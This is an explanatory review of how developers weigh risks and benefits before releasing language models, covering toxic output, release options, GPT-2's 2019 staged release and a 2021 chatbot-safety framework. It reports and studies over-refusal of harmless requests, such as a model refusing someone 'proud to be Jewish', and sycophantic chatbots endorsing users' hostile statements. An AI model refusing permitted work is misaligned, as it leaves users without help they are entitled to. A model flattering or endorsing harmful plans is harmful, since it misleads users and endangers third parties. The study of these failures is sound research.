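# Risk-benefit review before releasing language models that can produce harmful output

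## What is decided when a language model is released

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Release means making a model available to anyone outside the team that built it, whether as a supervised demonstration, a paid service or a downloadable file. A model that can write a useful letter can usually write a cruel one too, and even models with strong safeguards sometimes cause harm. The company that built the model, or occasionally a government, therefore has to decide whether the benefits justify the harm, and who may use the model on what terms.

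Harmful output is text from a model that injures, misleads or endangers its reader or a third party. Toxic content is harmful output that is abusive, hateful or demeaning. Conflict-inducing content is text that stirs up hostility between people or groups, even if it contains no rude language.

### Where harmful text comes from

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model until its predictions fit that text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, traces toxic output to this step. The formal aim is to represent the training text accurately, so where that text contains abuse, an untreated model meets the aim by giving abuse a high probability.

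Models can also produce harmful output when the user hasn't asked for it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that models could produce toxic text from innocuous openings, and that two collections of web text used for training held a significant amount of offensive and unreliable material. The lecture notes of Stanford CS324, a course on large language models, report results from this kind of test, scored by an automatic toxicity rater called the Perspective API. With no opening text, the worst of 100 samples scored about 50% for toxicity and the worst of 1,000 about 90%. For GPT-2, a model OpenAI built in 2019, the worst score after a harmless opening averaged 51%. Further training on non-toxic documents cut that to 37%, and steering the model's word choice as it wrote cut it to 32%. Current models do much better, but a large service will still produce harmful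 replies that were too rare to appear in a small test.

Removing toxic text from the training data can make a model's toxicity harder to reduce later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of posts, from none to 25%, from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic at first, but they were also better at distinguishing toxic text from harmless text. When the researchers then reduced toxicity by adjusting the models' internal activity during writing, models trained with a moderate share of 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. Because Olmo-1B is so small, the best share for a large model is unknown.

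Conflict-inducing text often starts with a person who wants it, and the request may look like office work. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported tests of such requests in its September 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Fable 5.1. Simulated users asked for things like a network of fictitious citizens to post on live platforms, or a government's message adapted for a new audience, and sometimes disguised the request as editing copy or sorting posts. Every message in such a campaign might be polite. The model helped with a campaign's legitimate messages but declined to write the posting schedule that would have made the campaign's accounts pass for independent voices.

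### Why the words alone do not settle it

Whether a slur does harm depends on its context. It frightens someone when it is part of a threat to a neighbour, but a novel may need it for an honest scene, and a hate-speech filter has to be trained on examples that contain it. The Stanford CS324 notes make the general point that models work with text, while the harm happens to people, either the user or whoever receives what the user passes on. Weidinger and colleagues add that the speaker's identity matters. Gay and transgender people have reclaimed "queer", and outsiders may now use it too, whereas many ethnic slurs remain acceptable only within the group. A model often has no way to identify the user.

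Automatic toxicity raters miss most of this, so a developer who uses one to count toxic replies gets a number only loosely related to injury. The Perspective API gave "He's gay" a toxicity score of 78% and gave 86% to a sentence about having read Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, but it gave "I hope you lose your right arm" a low score.

Toxicity is also a small part of the field. Weidinger and colleagues list 21 risks in six areas:

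- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaking someone's address
- misinformation, including bad medical or legal advice
- malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation
- harms of conversation itself, where people trust a human-sounding program too much
- damage to jobs, to the environment and to fair access

They mark each risk as already observed or only anticipated. They also state that they don't weigh benefits, so their list can supply only the risk side of a risk-benefit review.

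### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. At the two most open levels, the model has open weights, meaning the developer publishes its numerical parameters for download.

| Option | Example | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing has gone out |
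| Staged release | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes | The next stage; any size already downloaded stays out |
| Hosted access through a website or app | ChatGPT | The whole service, or one user's access |
| Access for programmers through an online interface (API) | GPT-3 at its launch | The same, and the developer can monitor and cap use |
| Downloadable weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Future versions only |
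| Fully open, with training data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Future versions only |

The middle rows are called structured access, in which people use the model through a service that the developer can monitor and withdraw. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. A developer can also lose this control. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because closing the service stops new replies but doesn't help people who have already acted on old ones.

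Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders study it far more thoroughly than they could through a chat window, and it leaves fewer decisions to a handful of rich companies. But anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety controls.

Two releases of one model can fall in the same row of the table and still differ a good deal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model released under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Choosing the safeguards and the customers is as much a part of the decision as choosing whether to release the model.

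### Benefit minus harm

The basic calculation is short. For each thing that might follow from a release, multiply how good or bad it would be by how probable it is, and add up the results. Do the same for not releasing, then compare:

net value = (expected benefit if released − expected benefit if withheld) − (expected harm if released − expected harm if withheld)

The "if withheld" terms are easy to forget. Even if a model is withheld, people will still write insults and use other companies' models. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. The same applies to benefits, so a model that drafts letters no better than its free competitors adds little benefit in that use.

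Harm from a hosted model accumulates until someone notices and switches the model off, but a developer cannot switch off copies that run on downloaded weights. A developer unsure of its estimates therefore has reason to prefer hosting, even if it brings somewhat less benefit.

Developers weigh the risks and benefits of a safeguard in the same way. Its drawback is usually over-refusal, which means the model declines harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the standard example, "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute the mistake to how developers teach refusal. Developers fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller dataset, using harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to associate refusal with any wording those requests share,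 including harmless wording.

Suppose a chatbot handles 2 billion messages a day and gives one harmful reply per 100,000, or 20,000 harmful replies a day. A filter would halve that number, but it would also wrongly refuse one harmless request in 1,000. Each day it would prevent 10,000 harmful replies and refuse about 2 million harmless requests, or 200 for each harmful reply prevented.

The company should switch the safeguard on if a typical harmful reply is worse than 200 people having to rephrase a question. But suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 harmful replies are insults and ten encourage someone to self-harm. If an insult is as bad as ten refusals, preventing the insults justifies about 100,000 of the 2 million refusals. Preventing the other ten replies must justify the rest, at roughly 190,000 refusals each. Many people would readily accept that tradeoff, but nobody measured how much worse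 those replies are than a refusal. A refusal is also not always trivial, since the person refused may have been asking how to help a suicidal friend.

The tradeoff between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones is also less fixed than the example suggests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the rates of these two errors. On one set of test questions, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the toxic ones. The corresponding rates were 0.26% and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, 0.80% and 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 40.70% and 11.70% for Airavata-7B. Tightening a single filter does trade one error for the other, but a developer with a poor model may need a better model to reduce both.

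### What the arithmetic leaves open

The people who benefit from a model's release are often not the people it harms. For example, a model may help a user harass a former partner who has never used it. Refusals also affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone "proud to be Jewish", on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The same group can thus be both targeted by abuse and wrongly refused by safeguards meant to prevent it, and a total of risks and benefits hides both harms. The Stanford CS324 notes also raise the question of what gives a company such as Google or Facebook the standing to make this tradeoff for everyone else, which better numbers would not answer.

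The rate of harmful replies is hard to measure. If testers sent 10,000 ordinary messages to the invented chatbot, nine times in ten they would see no harmful reply. They would need about 300,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Yet the verdict on the filter depends heavily on this rate. The filter makes 20 refusals per harm prevented if there is one harmful reply per 10,000 messages, and 2,000 if there is one per million.

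Developers work around this rarity by testing with requests they have written to be harmful. This gives firm figures for how a model responds to those requests, but not for how often it produces harmful output in real use. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the standing instructions it adds on its consumer website, leaving out its additional production safeguards both times. The instructions raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, and raised refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%. The gain looks large next to the added refusals, but the balance in practice depends on the mix of requests in real traffic, which a prepared test cannot measure. If one sensitive request in ten is harmful, the instructions cause less than one refusal of a benign request for each harmful response they prevent; if one in 1,000 is,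 they cause about 70.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models as judges, whose ratings agreed closely on refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance, where the stakes are highest.

### Totals and limits

Developers can set limits that no benefit can override, at least for the worst harms, instead of weighing those harms against benefits. For example, a developer might decide never to release a model that will help a stranger make a nerve agent, however useful it is for drafting letters. The developer then doesn't need a common unit for comparing weapons with letters, and the rule is harder to argue away in the week before a launch. Some companies, including xAI, have written acceptance criteria, which are limits that a model must meet before release.

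Setting a limit still requires awkward judgements. A system that answers billions of messages cannot avoid every harmful reply, so a workable limit tends to be a rate, which someone has to choose. A ceiling of one harmful reply per million would bar the invented chatbot even with its filter on, since it would still produce one per 200,000. Weidinger and colleagues expect people to disagree about where to set such thresholds, and think that language models may be unable to give the assurance required for some very high-stakes uses. A model that refuses every request would also meet a limit on harm alone, even though it would be useless.

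In practice developers mix the two methods. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, according to its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the trigger rate at under 5% of sessions. Queries that set off a filter went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is less disruptive than a flat refusal. Two months later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but kept the bar on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Cutting the blocks was weighing. The remaining bar looks like a limit, though not quite an absolute one, since by November biomedical researchers could apply for access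 to Mythos.

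## GPT-2: release in stages, 2019

Anthropic could loosen Claude Fable 5's biology filters two months after launch because it still ran the model on its own computers. OpenAI had a harder problem with GPT-2 in 2019, because researchers then usually published a model's weights, which a developer cannot take back. So OpenAI published the weakest version first, watched how people used it, and worked up to the strongest over nine months.

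OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote much more coherent text than its predecessors. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it invented an expedition and a biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. But only about half its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

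### The February decision

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model for fear that people would use such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It expected misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. The benefits it listed were writing assistants, better dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition. It did not estimate the likelihood or size of any of these harms or benefits.

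OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to reduce the number who would do so at first, and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on 42 interviews and gives an account from inside OpenAI. During 2018, staff played with the unfinished model, and some urged colleagues not to release it before the US midterm elections. A senior employee remembered sitting in an airport that winter, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being alarmed at how good the model had become. The employee also called the decision "a symbolic thing". OpenAI expected far more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to the idea of holding something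 back. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications of a new model design, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others did.

Given this second motive, withholding GPT-2 could be worthwhile even if the model itself was fairly harmless, as long as doing so made researchers more careful with later models. Much of the argument that followed was about how dangerous GPT-2 was, but that would not have settled whether to withhold it for someone at OpenAI who cared mainly about the precedent.

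The February announcement didn't promise that the larger versions would ever come out, only that OpenAI would discuss its strategy again in six months. The company adopted the term "staged release" in May. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them.)

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
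| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Useful applications seen, no malicious use found |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | Small gain in credibility, no strong evidence of misuse, help for detection research |

### What OpenAI learned between stages

OpenAI did some of the research itself and shared the larger versions with four university groups, which had to sign an agreement not to pass the model on or use it for anything other than the research.

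Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University studied whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. To imitate a real disinformation operation, a person generated samples and chose which ones to show readers. In one group, 72% of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The 72% is for a propagandist working with GPT-2, and the model would probably score lower without a person selecting its output. In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

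The Cornell group also asked people to rate the credibility of text from different model sizes out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In its November post, OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

That argument rests on marginal risk, but the baseline was a model that OpenAI itself had released in August. The August release had added 0.65 points, more than three times the 0.19 added by the final one. If a developer releases enough intermediate sizes, each increase can look small, and nobody ever has to justify the total. Average credibility also doesn't measure how many attempts a user needs to get a usable article, which affects how easily one person can produce a thousand.

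OpenAI fine-tuned an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The resulting detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but in August the company had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Such high accuracy is needed because people write most of the text on a website. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 95 of the machine's posts but also flags 495 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about ten human posts.

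OpenAI used detection as a reason to release the full model. It had found that larger models' text was harder to spot, but that detectors trained on this text were more accurate and more robust. Outside researchers could build such detectors more easily if they had the full model. OpenAI also published its own detector, and acknowledged that doing so would help adversaries evade it.

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism conducted the study closest to the harms at issue here. Its researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the fine-tuned models could write propaganda for each. Automatic detection was not very accurate on this text, but the researchers thought it could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

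The Middlebury result seems to be the strongest of the findings against publishing the weights, because anyone who has them can fine-tune them cheaply. Shevlane quotes an estimate by researchers at the software company Salesforce that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while fine-tuning BERT, a Google language model, for one reading task cost $3. OpenAI reported the Middlebury result in the post that released the full model, but did not explain how much it had influenced the decision. Extremists may always have had enough people to write propaganda, in which case a model would add little, and showing that GPT-2 can write propaganda doesn't settle whether they did.

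OpenAI also probed GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias, though it said its probes were not comprehensive. A group at the University of Oregon worked on its own tests. OpenAI put its findings in a model card, a short document describing a model's limitations, and called for common standards. It had set no level of bias that would have stopped a release, so it used the results as a warning to users.

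OpenAI found people using the smaller versions of GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and build question-answering systems for medical assistance, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Its staff looked for misuse by monitoring anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw some discussion of GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for either, and no actual cases.

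A small policy team did much of this work. The senior employee told Shevlane that in April a colleague had pointed out that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. OpenAI also chose the partners, interpreted their findings and set the dates. Later proposals for a neutral "staged release board" would have moved those judgements outside the company.

### Could anyone else build it?

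The most common objection was that withholding GPT-2 was futile, because the methods were public and others would soon copy it. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of copying it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a response for the teaching and research group fast.ai. Renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A patient team could buy eight and train the model in ten months for around $20,000. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was hurting students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious groups.

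The objection eventually proved mostly right. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him free. OpenAI's policy director talked to him and partly persuaded him not to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future AI, then argued that GPT-2 was not very dangerous but that a norm of caution was worth protecting, and Leahy decided against publishing. His model turned out to be considerably worse than OpenAI's.

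On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, though it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a full-size model. They too had free computing from Google, which according to Gokaslan wanted to show off its chips. In September Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style, such as that of a conspiracy-theory forum.

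Other groups did hold back. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and withheld the weights but published the training code. Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. That seems fair, since the delay was longer than the harshest critics predicted, but OpenAI lost control of the timetable before it had finished. OpenAI said in November that it had continued with its original plan, while the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

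### Did withholding the model make defence harder?

Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington thought the greatest danger was that researchers could not study large models before adversaries built their own. Zellers and colleagues there and at the Allen Institute for AI trained Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but designed to write fake news, and then adapted it to detect fake news. The team had considered using GPT-2, but OpenAI was then offering them only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or any way to change how it selected words. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. Withholding the model therefore gave some researchers a reason to build the copies that undercut OpenAI's release schedule.

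The objection seems to me a strong argument for giving many more researchers access, but a much weaker one for letting anyone download the model. When Shevlane suggested to Zellers that giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would not make the world safer, Zellers agreed and said the guns should go to researchers. A detector also helps only if websites run it on what people post. As a compromise, Grover's makers emailed their largest model to researchers who asked, but Zellers vetted them largely by searching for their names on Google.

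The digital-rights group EFF objected to the comparison with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a fix before publishing. EFF argued that no maker could fix society's readiness to believe fake news, and that delay would only slow public understanding while powerful institutions built their own models.

### The publicity

OpenAI briefed journalists before most researchers had heard of GPT-2, and many researchers saw the warning as advertising. The Next Web collected some of the reactions, including a joke by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, that every new human can also spread fake news, so perhaps people should stop making babies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, even if they didn't think this model was especially risky.

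Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its model unusually dangerous without also calling it unusually good. This makes it hard to tell an honest warning from a boast. Leahy said that OpenAI had made GPT-2 more attractive to copy by turning it into something mysterious and scary.

Howard took the warning more seriously than most critics, but on whether OpenAI should release the model he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." Release would bring misuse sooner, and he thought a couple of months' breathing space was valuable because people rarely prepare for a threat until they see it. But he also thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily find $100,000, while withholding the model would leave that government's targets without the same tools to recognise and answer the propaganda.

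### Nine months without observed misuse

OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." This statement is easy to overinterpret, because its value as evidence depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice any misuse. Suppose someone initially put the chance that a serious group was misusing GPT-2 at 50%. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of catching such a group, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If OpenAI had a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

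OpenAI was probably much more likely to notice misuse by amateurs who swapped tips on public forums than by a government that kept quiet. Howard feared misuse by a government most. OpenAI also could not rely on searching the web for GPT-2's writing, because its detector made too many mistakes. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

The nine months were also mostly a test of weaker models. Until August, the largest public version had less than a quarter of the full model's parameters, and by November full-size copies had been public for only about eleven weeks. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as text became more coherent. If there really was little misuse, that could mean GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that holding it back had worked. The record is decent evidence that the small versions did not lead to widespread visible abuse, but much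 weaker evidence about the full model, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn after release if misuse had appeared in December.

### Staged release since GPT-2

OpenAI changed its release method with its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which meant far fewer groups could afford to replicate it. OpenAI offered it only through structured access, with rules on what customers could build. Outside researchers could also apply to use it, but they did not receive a copy they could pass on.

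OpenAI again released a model one size at a time in 2021 with CLIP, which matches images with captions. The company had worried about surveillance, but users found a way to steer image generators with CLIP, a use OpenAI had not considered a high priority. The best argument for staged release is that some uses become known only when outsiders have the model.

Developers now stage access to the most capable models more often by customer and by safeguard than by size. Organisations must apply to use Anthropic's Mythos, for example, and in 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer can learn almost nothing about a current model from the 2019 measurements, such as the 95% detection rate for GPT-2's text or the 6.91 out of ten that readers gave it.

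## An eight-part framework for releasing chatbots, 2021

OpenAI worked out its policy for GPT-2 as it went along, and two years later chatbot researchers still had no agreed way to decide whether to release a model. In 2020, for example, Google cited safety as a reason for not opening a demo of its chatbot Meena to outsiders. It did not publish the model either, which made its experiments hard to reproduce. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) offered researchers eight things to consider and a set of quick tests. ("E2E", or end-to-end, means that the chatbot learns to reply directly from examples of conversation.) Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Facebook, which had built its own chatbot, BlenderBot.

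### Three kinds of chatbot harm

A chatbot may say something offensive itself. Dinan and colleagues call this the instigator effect, or Tay effect, after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and shut down the same month because it was producing abuse. What counts as offensive depends partly on the audience. A chatbot called Alana once read out a news article saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is a problem only if children are listening.

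A chatbot may also agree with a user's offensive statement. This is called the yea-sayer effect, or the ELIZA effect, after an early program that mostly repeated people's own words back to them. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women:(".

Finally, a chatbot may give unsafe advice when someone's health or life is at stake, which the paper calls the impostor effect. In a 2018 study, a participant asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks would be safe while taking the opioid OxyContin. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers classed the potential harm as death, although Siri had said nothing rude or false.

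The yea-sayer effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's harmful statement, is the easiest to miss. If a user writes that the family next door are vermin and somebody should drive them out, a chatbot that replies "I agree with you!" tells an angry person that the plan has support. A filter that checks only the chatbot's reply will let it through, because all the hostility is in the user's message. Chatbots often receive such messages, and Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% to 30% of what users say to them is abusive. In one experiment, changing the subject worked best at stopping users from repeating the abuse, but it can also look like tacit approval.

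In 2021 the evidence for this effect was mostly a few bad replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots, one of which tended to endorse whatever the user had done. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. That chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments covering 2,405 people in all, and found that a single conversation was enough to reduce willingness to make amends.

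The disputes were fairly minor, and the study measured what people said they would do, so the result may not carry over to hatred between groups. Still, users rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality. A developer that released whichever chatbot users preferred would have picked the one that made quarrels worse. An overly agreeable update to ChatGPT reached users in April 2025, six months before the study first appeared.

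### The eight parts, applied to two releases

Dinan and colleagues apply their framework to two imaginary releases of the same chatbot. A team has trained the chatbot, which has several billion parameters, mostly on English conversations from the internet. The team wants to publish the weights so that other researchers can reproduce and extend the work. It also wants to put a small demo on a website so that people without technical training can try the chatbot.

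The team begins with intended use. It writes down what each release is for, who should benefit and whether that form of release is necessary, and later checks whether the purpose has changed. The weights are for research, though someone could build a product with them. The demo might collect conversations for study, with users' consent, or show the public what chatbots can and cannot do. Asking whether each release is necessary seems the most useful step here, since a team that mainly wants to inform the public can do so with the demo, without publishing the weights.

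The team next considers the audience. It cannot know how many people will download the weights, but most of them will probably be able to program and will know something about the technology. It can set the exact number of demo users, but they may know little about how a chatbot goes wrong. Language and culture matter for both releases. For example, "please" makes a request polite in English, but speakers in Arabic-speaking cultures may find it awkward or even rude between close friends.

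Before running any tests, the team then tries to imagine the good and bad effects of the release. It can look at what happened after similar releases, or ask how a science-fiction writer would turn the project into a dystopia. It has to imagine what strangers might build with the weights, but for the demo it can concentrate on what might happen in a conversation. Dinan and colleagues warn against making the decision based on imagined harms without also considering the benefits.

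Impact investigation means measuring the effects the team has imagined. Before either release, human raters or automatic tools can estimate how often the chatbot misbehaves and in what circumstances. The team can also test the demo on a small group that resembles its eventual visitors. Dinan and colleagues supply tests only for harms and leave each team to work out how to measure benefits, because those depend more on the application.

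To gather wider viewpoints, the paper suggests that a team publishing weights talk to other researchers and potential users, perhaps at a workshop, and that a team opening a demo collect comments from trial users. These groups may not include the people an abusive reply would target. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a shorter, peer-reviewed version by the same authors, improves on this by adding advocacy groups and expert representatives of social groups.

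Policies are the rules for access. The team could publish the weights under a restrictive licence, or in stages as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It could also send them only to researchers who apply, though someone would then have to read the applications. For the demo, the team could require a password, set a minimum age, limit the number of visitors, bar people who abuse it, and withdraw access if a new harm appears.

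For transparency, researchers who download the weights should get a model card that includes the test results. Visitors to the demo need a much shorter document covering who is responsible, what could go wrong, how to report it, and the fact that they are talking to a machine. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which medium-length privacy notices informed people best.

The last part is feedback. People who use the weights can report problems on a public page, and visitors to the demo can report them within the demo itself. The team can then issue a corrected model. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of published weights may be hard to control. Yet they do not ask for stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a demo, which is odd because the team cannot undo the release of weights as it can a demo.

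### Whose view of the risk?

The framework comes from value-sensitive design, an approach in which engineers consider people's values throughout a technology's development. Values here are whatever people think important in life, such as privacy, companionship or education. Designers work out who will be affected and what they care about, study those people through surveys, interviews and experiments, and test whether the technology helps or hinders what they value. They repeat these steps as they learn more. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) applied the approach to designing chatbots with the people they affect, well before release is considered.

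Dinan and colleagues use the example of a companion chatbot for lonely people. It might need intimate conversations as training data, so developers would have to weigh relief from loneliness against privacy. It might also comfort millions of people and harm a handful. Someone who adds up benefits and harms may accept that outcome, but others may object that the handful have a right not to be harmed.

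Consulting people does not easily settle such questions, because their judgments of risk depart from the statistics. They struggle with large numbers and respond more to stories, so one transcript of a chatbot encouraging self-harm may sway a meeting more than the rate of such replies per million conversations. They also feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and they hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold other people. Dinan and colleagues conclude that most people will find the balance attractive only if the benefits far outweigh the harms.

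The makeup of a development team may also affect how it judges risk. In surveys, white men rated the same behaviours as less risky than women and non-white men did, so a team made up mainly of white men may see less danger in a chatbot than many of its users would. The surveys alone don't show which group is mistaken, and people who get more abuse may rate it as riskier because it is riskier for them.

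It is also hard for a team to decide when to correct people's judgement and when to defer to it. Dinan and colleagues imagine a parent who falls ill from worry that a companion chatbot is making their child incapable of human friendship. Even if the data show no such effect, the worry has harmed the parent. Clear information may help, but it does not remove every fear.

One technique in the paper comes closer to a rule. A "value dam" rules out any option that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose, while a "value flow" is something many people want. A team could discard the options ruled out by dams and choose the most popular of the rest.

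Suppose the team asks 1,000 people whether the demo should store conversations for research. Of these, 700 like the idea of storing them, but 60 strongly object. Deleting them appeals to 550, and only ten strongly object. If the dam is set at 5% strong objections, the team must delete the conversations, but at 10% it can store them. The paper does not specify where to set the dam. A minority that makes up 1% of the public could be the main target of a chatbot's abuse and still be too small to reach either threshold. Some people might also strongly oppose withholding the model, so a dam could rule out both releasing and withholding it.

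### What the 2021 tests measured

Dinan and colleagues tested BlenderBot in two sizes, DialoGPT (a Microsoft chatbot), GPT-2, and Kuki, which works largely from hand-written rules. Each answered 180 messages in each of four settings. The safe messages came from paid workers told to chat pleasantly. A second set came from Twitter, and a third from messages people had labelled unsafe. The adversarial messages came from conversations in which people tried to goad a chatbot into abuse.

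Three tools then checked every reply: a list of offensive words, a small classifier trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, and the Perspective API, with any score above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged.

| Chatbot | Safe | Twitter | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, small | 1.11 | 16.67 | 18.89 | 19.44 |
| BlenderBot, large | 2.78 | 15.00 | 28.33 | 23.33 |
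| DialoGPT | 8.89 | 13.33 | 44.44 | 19.44 |
| GPT-2 | 12.78 | 11.11 | 40.56 | 36.11 |
| Kuki | 6.11 | 9.44 | 26.67 | 9.44 |

These scores are out of date, but the disagreement between the tools is still instructive. The classifier flagged all 23 replies behind GPT-2's 12.78% on safe messages, and the other two tools flagged none of them. In this setting, a team would have ranked GPT-2 worst of the five if it relied on the classifier and best if it relied on the Perspective API.

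Some of the flags were plainly wrong. The larger BlenderBot had only five flagged replies to safe messages, one of which said that it preferred whiskey to wine. People had trained the classifier to catch anything they would not send to someone they had just met online, and it may have reacted to the mention of alcohol. The tools probably also missed some replies they should have flagged. DialoGPT's rate fell from 44.44% on unsafe messages to 19.44% on adversarial ones, perhaps because the abuse there was subtler and either the chatbot or the tools failed to recognise it.

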